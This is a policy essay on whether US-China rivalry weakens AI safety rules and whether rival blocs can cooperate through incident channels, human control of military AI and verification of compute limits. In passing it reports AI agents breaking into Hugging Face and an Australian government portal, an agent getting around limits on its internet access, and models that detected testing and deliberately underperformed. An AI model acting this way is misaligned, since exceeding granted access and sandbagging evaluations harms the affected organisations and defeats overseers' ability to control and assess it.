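Four cases are too few to tell which condition mattered most. The Montreal Protocol had open accession, a shared danger, good measurement and affordable substitutes all at once, so we cannot tell whether it would have survived without one of them. Causation may also be reversed, since governments that already want to cooperate may choose limits they can verify.

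These cases are also famous partly because they lasted. The American plan of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control was never adopted, and arrangements that governments discussed and then dropped are even easier to overlook. If many failed attempts also had a shared danger and open membership, those conditions predict success less reliably than they appear to.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was open to every state and dealt with a danger they all shared, but it had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

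## Does rivalry between blocs weaken safety rules inside them?

The case for an allied bloc depends on its members requiring their developers to test frontier models carefully. Critics argue that rivalry with another bloc makes this less likely, because anyone who opposes a safety rule can claim that it would help the rival. If they are right, a bloc could gain a lead over China and then lack the political will to use it for careful testing.

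### How talk of a race could start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could increase the risk of conflict, and that talk of a race might do harm by itself. They thought such talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

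Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at the University of Cambridge, went further in a 2025 essay, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. His warning can be set out in three steps:

1. American officials come to believe that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that whoever builds it first will dominate the world.
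2. Acting on that belief, they restrict China's access to technology and avoid rules that might slow American developers.
3. Chinese leaders conclude from this that the United States is racing, and start to race themselves.

The result is a security dilemma that begins with a mistake about what the other side wants.

Plenty of evidence shows that companies have promoted the belief in the first step. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded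 by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the same argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to safety-test powerful models before releasing them.

Politicians of both parties believe the United States has to beat China in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator who each said so in 2025.

The second step is less certain, because the same belief has led to opposite policies on safety. Biden's officials told reporters that they planned every move to keep China from winning. They restricted chip exports, but also used an executive order to require developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said Biden's officials had used it to hold back American companies without asking whether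 China would do the same to its own.

The third step has the least evidence. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained about the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance. The participant said the line made things harder for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument predicts this effect, but the evidence here is one person's remark.

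### Is China racing towards AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to build AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national priority.

China's policy documents mostly supported them at the time. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main plan for using AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, partly to strengthen the economy as the population ages. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials preoccupied with adoption and state control.

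The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is more ambiguous. The government promises in it to explore ways of developing "general artificial intelligence", a Chinese term that can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. Transformer considers the wording cautious. But ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that the second meaning no longer fits, because the new plan treats this goal separately from general-purpose large models. If so, AGI is now an official research aim, though the government has promised only to explore it, which is far short of a crash programme.

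Spending gives little sign of a state-led race. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. The projection leaves out government spending. Low spending doesn't prove low ambition, since export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Stronger evidence is that Beijing has not gathered its chips into one project, and that it turned away most of the H200s it could have had.

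However, the Chinese state is becoming more involved. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists a report from May that the state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead a financing round for DeepSeek. It would be the fund's first public investment in a Chinese developer of language models. In 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in support over five years, spread across the whole AI industry.

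Chinese companies are much more open about wanting AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing it. In January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next, where leading researchers from four Chinese developers spoke, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). At a summit with several of the same speakers, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap with American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

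By late 2026 Chinese developers were also talking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". To the blogger, Chinese companies seem to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers also compete in other ways. Brookings researcher Kyle Chan, quoted in Transformer, names efficiency and adoption among them.

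On this evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while their government cares more about putting AI to use than about being first. The claim about the government is less certain now than it was in 2025. According to another article in The Wire China, it is a mistake to infer from Beijing's interest in deployment that it does not take AGI seriously. The sceptical accounts are also not fully independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the 2025 essay and co-wrote both the first Wire China article and the study on which Transformer's account is based. Nobody can rule out a secret programme, although one large enough to rival the American companies would need chips and data centres that are hard to hide.

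### Trump, guardrails and the White House Accord

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", still shaped American policy in 2026. The administration used it to promise fewer regulatory barriers and to discourage state AI laws. In September, after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said the United States was "leading China, and all others", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. He also said a smart president was all the control AI needed.

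Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that they had agreed to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An auditor could still be useful if it had full access to unreleased models and could publish its findings. On the same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

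His language changed again in November. The day after meeting Xi Jinping, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. This offers a way to test his earlier argument. If Washington avoids regulating its own developers because it fears falling behind China, an agreement that also restrained China should make domestic rules easier to accept. If the administration still opposed those rules, that fear was probably not its main reason.

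China's example suggests that rivalry can also be used to argue for more regulation. In November 2026, Fu Xiaoqiang, the head of a research institute linked to Chinese intelligence, accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain their adversaries, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026). He wanted China to depend less on foreign technology, but also to pass AI laws faster. Such laws might not make frontier models safer, because Fu was worried about deepfakes and "cognitive manipulation" as well as accidents. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) similarly describes a government that fears people using AI to tear society apart more than it fears rogue agents.

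### Restraint in spite of the rival

American states kept passing AI laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York finalized its RAISE Act that spring, and it will apply from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawfare reports that supporters of a federal moratorium on state AI laws have run advertisements arguing that "we can't let China get the upper hand". But the Senate voted 99 to 1 against one version of the moratorium in July 2025.

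Developers also stopped some of their own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its newest models for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training and tool use by its most capable models. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

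These pauses show that a developer can stop without waiting for its Chinese rivals to do the same. But both companies acted after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the pauses are little evidence of whether they would stop before an accident. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. And a two-week pause uses less than a tenth of a six-month lead, so it hardly tests whether a developer would accept a real risk of falling behind.

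The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is weaker evidence, because signing a letter is easy and binds nobody. But it shows that a call for restraint could attract public support while politicians were talking about a race. In November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari went further and called for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

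### The race inside the bloc

Keeping chips from China does not stop American companies from racing each other. Suppose one American developer is a month ahead of another and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it delays a release by more than a month, its American competitor overtakes it, so it can use only one month of its six-month lead over China. If the two American companies agree to wait, the leader can delay for almost six months, and its competitor for almost five, before the Chinese developer catches up.

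Anthropic had once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases in which it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is one of the clearest cases of competition weakening a safety commitment, and a domestic competitor would have the same effect as one in a rival bloc.

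Amodei's proposal that developers in democratic countries agree on standards and limits to their pace therefore implies that export controls are not enough. Export controls might give a bloc more time, but its companies need an agreement or a law before they can use that time for testing. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed his call to "pace the frontier", a phrase that Catherine Thorbecke calls "incredibly hollow" in The Straits Times. Agreeing was easy because none of them had to accept a delay of a specific number of months or a limit on training.

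A private agreement would also be fragile. American competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and any company that stayed out could take the others' customers. A law could solve both problems by setting the same waiting period for every company.

Zuckerberg has suggested a different limit, under which developers would use most of their compute to serve customers and not for recursive self-improvement. In ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, says the proposal would apply to Meta too. The limit would slow the most worrying kind of research, but outsiders would need to see how each company used its chips. It also suits Meta, which already has billions of users to serve.

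### The warning that reached Australia late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August. The government heard about it on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the intrusion and at least ten days after OpenAI knew.

Australia is one of Washington's closest allies, and several existing arrangements might have carried a warning.

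| Arrangement | What it could have done | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Alert a fellow signatory | It deals with supply chains and has no known duty to report incidents |
| Five Eyes | Pass on what American agencies knew | No general federal law required OpenAI to tell those agencies |
| The network of AI safety institutes | Help to explain why the agent did it | It compares testing methods and is not an emergency line |
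| National cybersecurity agencies | Take a report from OpenAI and secure the portal | Nothing in the alliance obliged OpenAI to call |

The cybersecurity agencies were the best place to report the intrusion. Australia's cyber centre takes such reports around the clock and works closely with its American counterpart. OpenAI could have contacted the centre directly on the day it discovered what had happened, without waiting for diplomats, but the alliance had no rule requiring OpenAI to do so. Members could require any developer whose system enters an ally's network to notify that ally's cyber agency and the developer's own government at the same time, within 72 hours.

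Neither the European Code nor California's law required OpenAI to notify the Australian government. Reports under the Code go to European authorities, and reports under California's law go to a state office.

Even a strict reporting rule would have fixed only the second part of the delay, because OpenAI could not report an intrusion it hadn't noticed. To notice intrusions sooner, developers need to keep records of what their agents do and check them quickly. Prompt detection of the Australian intrusion in June could have warned OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July.

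There is no public evidence that rivalry with China caused the delay. OpenAI may have needed time to work out which files the agent had opened, or may have wanted to avoid embarrassment. But the incident shows that allies can build a bloc around a common rival without agreeing to warn each other about accidents. Two weeks after the Australian government found out, the US government announced an incident channel with China.

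### Is the rivalry a cause or an excuse?

Those who consider the rivalry real say it does not depend on rhetoric. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the AGI race will intensify because the United States and China are already competing more broadly. China could also catch up without racing. According to 80,000 Hours, its best models are about six months behind, so if American developers stopped for a year and Chinese developers carried on as before, the Chinese would be ahead. Sacks concluded from a similar estimate that "every month counts".

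This is a good answer to Ó hÉigeartaigh, because a country can lose its lead to a competitor that never set out to win. But it is an argument only against long delays. A rule that makes developers publish their safety plans or report accidents would use up hardly any of a six-month lead, and even a month of compulsory testing would leave five months.

Going faster may also gain a country less than it seems. According to Lawfare, others quickly copy new AI methods, so a country that races ahead can help its competitors advance too. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that 16 times as much compute would give the United States a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers could not distil its models. Distillation cuts that lead by about half. On those figures, protecting models against copying could add more than six months to the lead without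 any reduction in testing.

If fear of China causes weak safety rules, opponents of regulation should object most to rules that cause long delays, and object less when the United States is far ahead. If that fear is an excuse, they will cite China whatever the rule. Company lobbying looks more like an excuse, since companies have cited China when discussing facial recognition, safety testing and state laws. OpenAI did so for every proposal in its comments on the AI Action Plan, including one for looser copyright limits on training data. Yet an argument that serves a company's interests can still be sincere, and some of these rules might have slowed developers.

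California offers a rough test of whether the argument changes decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, mainly objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. DeepSeek then made the American lead look much smaller, which should have made a safety law harder to pass. Yet Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto. Fear of China may have helped make SB 53 milder than SB 1047, but companies that disliked the cost of the earlier bill would have wanted a milder law anyway.

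The change of US president in 2025 also suggests that rivalry alone does not determine safety rules. Biden and Trump both wanted to beat China, but only Biden required developers to share their safety tests. Their broader differences over regulation probably explain more of that contrast than the rivalry does. Rendall and colleagues add that Trump's willingness to sell H200 chips to China does not fit a government determined to race. Sacks would answer that winning means getting the world to use American technology, which is a commercial contest and gives little reason to skip a safety test.

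Rivalry has therefore given opponents of regulation a useful argument, but there is no good evidence that it decided the outcome in most of these cases. Its effect is easy to underestimate, since nobody can count the rules that officials never proposed for fear of looking soft on China. Opponents could also keep using the argument indefinitely. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian spoke to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down. When asked how big a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer.

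## Can rival blocs manage shared dangers together?

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI without first settling how large the American lead should be. They don't have to trust each other to keep an agreement, as long as neither gains much by breaking it. As a rough rule, a government will cheat if

gain from cheating > chance of detection × cost of detection

Suppose a government gains 2 by hiding an accident but loses 5 if the other side finds out. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the expected loss is 1, so the government does better to hide the accident. If the chance is 60 percent, the expected loss is 3, so the government does better to disclose the accident.

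### Four agreements that need little trust

| Agreement | What a cheater gains | How the other side would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | It hides a failure and what its systems can do | The victim traces the intrusion, or an insider talks, perhaps months later |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | It can launch a few minutes sooner | Probably only through spies or defectors |
| Keeping dangerous tools from non-state groups | It earns money and influence from open release, or attacks through a proxy | At once if a developer publishes the weights, but perhaps only after an attack if someone passes them on in secret |
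| Exchanging test methods | It learns the rival's methods and holds back its own best ones | Each side can check whether a method works, but not what the other has kept back |

If an American AI agent escapes into Chinese networks, or a Chinese agent into American ones, the government of the country it came from has a selfish reason to warn its rival, because silence could make an accident look like an attack. That government is more tempted to stay silent when the agent has done little damage and the victim may never notice.

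A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control is the hardest to check, because inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret software in the world. The promise may hold anyway, because few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without their approval. The exception is a weaker nuclear state that fears a first strike, and such a state would also have the most reason to hide any automation.

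An agreement to keep dangerous tools from terrorists would resemble the one among nuclear exporters, but it would require more of China, because Chinese companies publish more of the leading open-weight models.

Sharing methods for testing AI models is the easiest way for rival blocs to start cooperating, because each side can try the other's methods on its own models. But a developer that knows the exact questions can train a model to pass, and a good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen contains some dangerous knowledge. The two sides could share how they build and score such tests while keeping the questions secret.

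### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. The two governments issued separate accounts of the talks, and the Biden administration never held a second round.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. The agreement is still the clearest commitment between them on military AI, because it names a weapon and a decision. It does not cover the software that detects an attack or recommends a response, so a president could make the final decision in a few minutes based on a machine's mistake.

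Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would help Washington understand China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials know this too, so they have a reason to say little in the talks.

The first round took place in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry said it was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as risks that a formal line of communication between the governments might cover, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026).

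On 25 September the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and an incident channel through which each government can warn the other of a serious AI event. The next exchange was due by November. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) also reports that Trump said before the summit that he would like to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi called for keeping AI under human control.

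Bessent described a fuller agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of decisions, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay for the Chinese magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri likewise thinks the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

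### What did Trump and Xi agree on 19 November?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He added that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

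No written statement from the meeting contains this agreement, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. China's state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry did not mention military limits either, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The evidence for the agreement is therefore one American official's account of a conversation, and Xi's public words are consistent with the agreement but don't confirm it.

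Bessent's version covers more weapons than the Lima statement but is much vaguer. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. If one approval is enough, an officer could send out a thousand drones that each choose their own targets, and still keep the promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

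Both armed forces also have reasons to prefer the loose reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it act faster than its enemies. In September, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Liao thinks clear limits would also help commanders, who might otherwise follow a machine's recommendation under the pressure of war. He would like the two sides to work through concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a conflict. That would be a good first exercise for the dialogue, since neither side would have to reveal a weapon.

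### Is the incident channel working?

No public evidence shows that the incident channel was working by early December 2026. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

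It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, but neither government has said publicly that it went ahead. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and Washington may count that as the promised exchange, but a conversation between leaders can't settle who answers the telephone. The officials may also have met in private.

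Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for a channel to work, each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents to domestic authorities. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and appoint technical staff to handle the warnings. The first step is a particular problem for the United States, which has no general federal law requiring such reports, so a company could keep an accident to itself and leave Washington unable to warn Beijing.

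The threshold for warnings would determine how often the two sides used the channel. Triolo suggests that the channel should cover any AI agent that gets unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In Australia, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government portal. If one did the same in China, Triolo's threshold would require a warning, but the one Chan expects probably would not. A low threshold would give both sides practice and early notice, but it would also regularly inform each side of the other's failures.

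Washington and Beijing have had telephone lines before, but China has not always answered. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular contact between the people who run a line may therefore matter as much as the line itself. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends "a habit of talking".

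US and Chinese naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review a year of encounters at sea and in the air against rules they had agreed earlier, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). AI officials could review a year of incidents in the same way. However, even the military talks have been slow to produce written agreements. Officials are still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing revealed after the September summit. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the delay to differing views within the American administration.

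### Could rivals verify limits on compute and training?

Rival blocs can share warnings and test methods with little verification. Limits on how much compute developers use, or how fast they train new models, would require a great deal, because a side that cheated could take the lead. Amodei's proposal to coordinate with authoritarian states on the pace of AI depends on such verification.

| What an inspector wants to know | How to find out | How mature the method is |
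|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, power connections, building permits | In use, though small or disguised sites escape it |
| How many chips each side has | Sales records, serial numbers, visits | Possible in principle, but smuggling makes the records incomplete |
| Where a particular chip is | The time it takes to answer a signal | Early versions exist |
| What a chip has been computing | Records kept during training, which inspectors check by repeating part of the work | Laboratory research |
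| Whether a developer has found a better method | Mostly interviews, insiders and spies | No reliable method |

The largest AI projects are the easiest to detect by satellite. A hundred thousand H100 chips need roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, which is as much electricity as a small city uses. The 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek reported training its V3 model would need about 3 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres use. Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit on giant training runs, but they would miss an efficient run that uses far fewer chips.

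The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after contacting it, the signal travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. This rules out Beijing, as long as nobody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip.

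Finding out what chips were used for is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors its training data and a log of the training run. The inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of the run and check that the results matched the saved records.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer secretly used 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden run, the chance that a random sample of 300 would miss all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so they would miss those in a hidden data centre.

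Inspectors could also learn trade or military secrets. Researchers have suggested doing the checks on a sealed computer that reports only whether the developer obeyed the rule, but both sides would have to trust the computer. That trust would be hard to establish when most of the chips are American. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, when members of Congress wanted to require tracking in exported chips. Jointly designed equipment might reassure both sides, but no rival states have yet tested it.

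For now, rival blocs could verify a rough limit on the size of declared data centres, though they might miss hidden ones. They could not verify a promise to stop research on self-improving AI or to run fewer agents, so a treaty containing either promise would depend on intelligence services and whistleblowers to detect violations.

### Bodies with members from both sides

The United Nations has two new bodies that include both powers, though the United States resisted one of them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject. It planned the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and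 Paraguay against. The panel nevertheless includes both American and Chinese scientists.

The panel summarises research without telling governments what to do, and military AI is outside its remit. Its summaries could still spare American and Chinese negotiators some arguments, for example if experts from both countries have already agreed in writing that a certain test shows a dangerous ability. The panel has no power to enter a laboratory or demand a model, so it depends on what developers publish. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so he is unlikely to let a UN body acquire such powers.

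The network of AI safety institutes has the technical staff that the UN panel lacks, but its membership is narrower. Its founders in November 2024 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Their experts have run the same tests on the same models to find out why results differ between laboratories. China, Russia and India were not founding members. Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in 2025.

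Excluding China only partly limits what the network can test, because anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model. The British institute has already done so. But outsiders cannot test a model that a Chinese company keeps private, and Beijing is considering keeping more models private. Chinese experts could join a limited exercise without becoming members. For example, they and the network could test the same open-weight model for its ability to escape from a sealed environment, then compare scores.

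Scientists have also met without their governments. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on "red lines" for AI. They agreed that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and that none should help design weapons of mass destruction. The red lines aren't binding, but they are useful because officials can adopt wording that experts on both sides have already accepted.

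A Cold War case shows how technical work can prepare for an agreement. In 1976, on a Swedish initiative, scientists from both blocs began designing a worldwide system for exchanging earthquake data, which can reveal underground nuclear tests. They ran large trials of it long before governments agreed in 1996 to ban all such tests. Secret AI training runs are harder to detect, because they give off no signal comparable to the seismic waves from an explosion, which can be measured without the testing country's cooperation. But AI researchers could still test inspection methods before any treaty requires them.

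### Could states in the middle certify AI for both sides?

If neither power will accept the other's inspectors, it might accept those of a third country. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, builds a theory of how this could happen:

1. Nobody fully understands how a large AI model reaches its answers, and companies and governments have reasons to keep what they do know secret.
2. Regulators therefore rely on procedures they can check, such as audits and certificates.
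3. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises.
4. Technologically advanced states with ties to both can gain influence by certifying, mediating and translating between them.

Tran calls these countries "technological swing states" and studies three of them. South Korea delays its choices. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, and it persuaded Washington to let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment. Singapore cooperates with different partners on different subjects, and its voluntary AI governance framework combines rules from several places. India used its 2023 leadership of the G20 group of large economies to shift discussion from security towards development.

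These cases show that middle states can protect their own interests and influence the wording of agreements. None shows a middle state certifying a Chinese or American model to the satisfaction of the rival government. South Korea's waivers were a concession to its companies, and Tran reports that by mid-2025 the Trump administration was hinting that it might revoke them. Tran presents the study as an initial exploration and does not claim that a central position leads directly to influence.

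The first step of the argument also weakens the fourth. Tran compares AI to medicine, where regulators approve drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because clinical trials show what they do. But some AI models have detected that they were being tested and performed below their ability, which a drug cannot do. A certificate from Singapore could therefore prove that a developer had followed a procedure without giving Beijing much evidence about whether the model was safe.

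Middle states have also had little success as mediators on military AI. The Netherlands held the first of a series of international summits in February 2023, and both the United States and China endorsed its call for responsible use. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document and China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, neither did. The Netherlands is still trying, and its foreign minister and China's have since backed international rules for military AI and a continuing dialogue on export controls, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad, citing the South China Morning Post. Their joint statement is progress, but the United States, China's main military rival, did not sign it.

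Hosting talks is a more realistic job for a middle state. In April 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions, who agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research. A middle state can also inspect data centres on its own territory. Chinese companies rent computing power in Southeast Asia, often on American chips, so Singapore or Malaysia could confirm to both sides how many chips a data centre contains. Counting chips doesn't require understanding how AI models work, and the host already has the legal power to enter the building.

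A mediator needs working relations with both powers. Washington objects to partners taking a substantial part in China's WAICO, so Singapore could lose the ties that make it useful as a mediator if it did so. American officials don't all take the same position. The Korea Times reports that on 1 December Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said the administration was not forcing countries in the region to make an "existential choice". He was speaking about the balance of power in Asia rather than AI memberships, but a government deciding whether to join WAICO would want to know which department's position the president shares.

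### Do blocs make the talks easier?

In principle, blocs could simplify negotiations. Two leaders can agree more quickly than almost 200 governments, and each can then bring its partners into the agreement. A bloc could also relay warnings. If a Chinese AI agent escaped into networks around the world, Beijing could alert Washington, which would alert its allies.

So far, the United States and China have negotiated only for themselves, and neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has a known part in the incident channel. Washington could not easily commit its partners to an agreement. According to El Balad, the Dutch foreign minister insists that export controls are his country's own decision, and he opposes an American bill that would tighten restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. An American negotiator therefore could not confidently offer China a change in Dutch policy, either tighter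 or looser.

Many safety agreements would lose little if only the United States and China signed them, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. The harder task for each government would be to bind its own companies. A limit on compute would need other countries to join, because American and Chinese developers also use data centres abroad and could evade the limit by renting chips in a country that had not agreed to it.

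Supporters of a bloc also argue that its lead makes the rival more willing to negotiate. Bessent said in May 2026 that he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to start from American practices and values, then extend them to the world. His claim about talks cannot be tested, and an American minister has reason to credit American strength. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a discussion reported by VOA that the present gap complicates any cooperation because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A state with that belief will hesitate to accept limits that would leave it in second place.

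The opposite worry is that boundaries ruin the talks, and the evidence for this is mixed. The US Commerce Department announced its new controls on foreign data centres three days before Trump was to meet Xi, but the meeting still took place and Xi spoke in favour of human control. Talks on AI at the presidential level therefore survived a serious dispute over chips, perhaps partly because they required so little of either side.

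Beijing has broken off technical talks over other disputes. It suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. Safety talks were convenient to withhold because Washington wanted them. AI talks could become so too, and they are especially vulnerable because they are part of the trade consultations. Bessent and vice-premier He Lifeng, who led the September round according to United Daily News, also lead the negotiations on tariffs and minerals.

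This arrangement helps with bargaining, because both men can reach their presidents and either can trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another. Linking subjects in this way is dangerous for an emergency line, though, because a government that walks out over chips should still be able to report a runaway AI agent. The two countries could keep the broader dialogue in the trade talks, give the incident channel to permanent technical staff, and promise in writing to answer it during any dispute.
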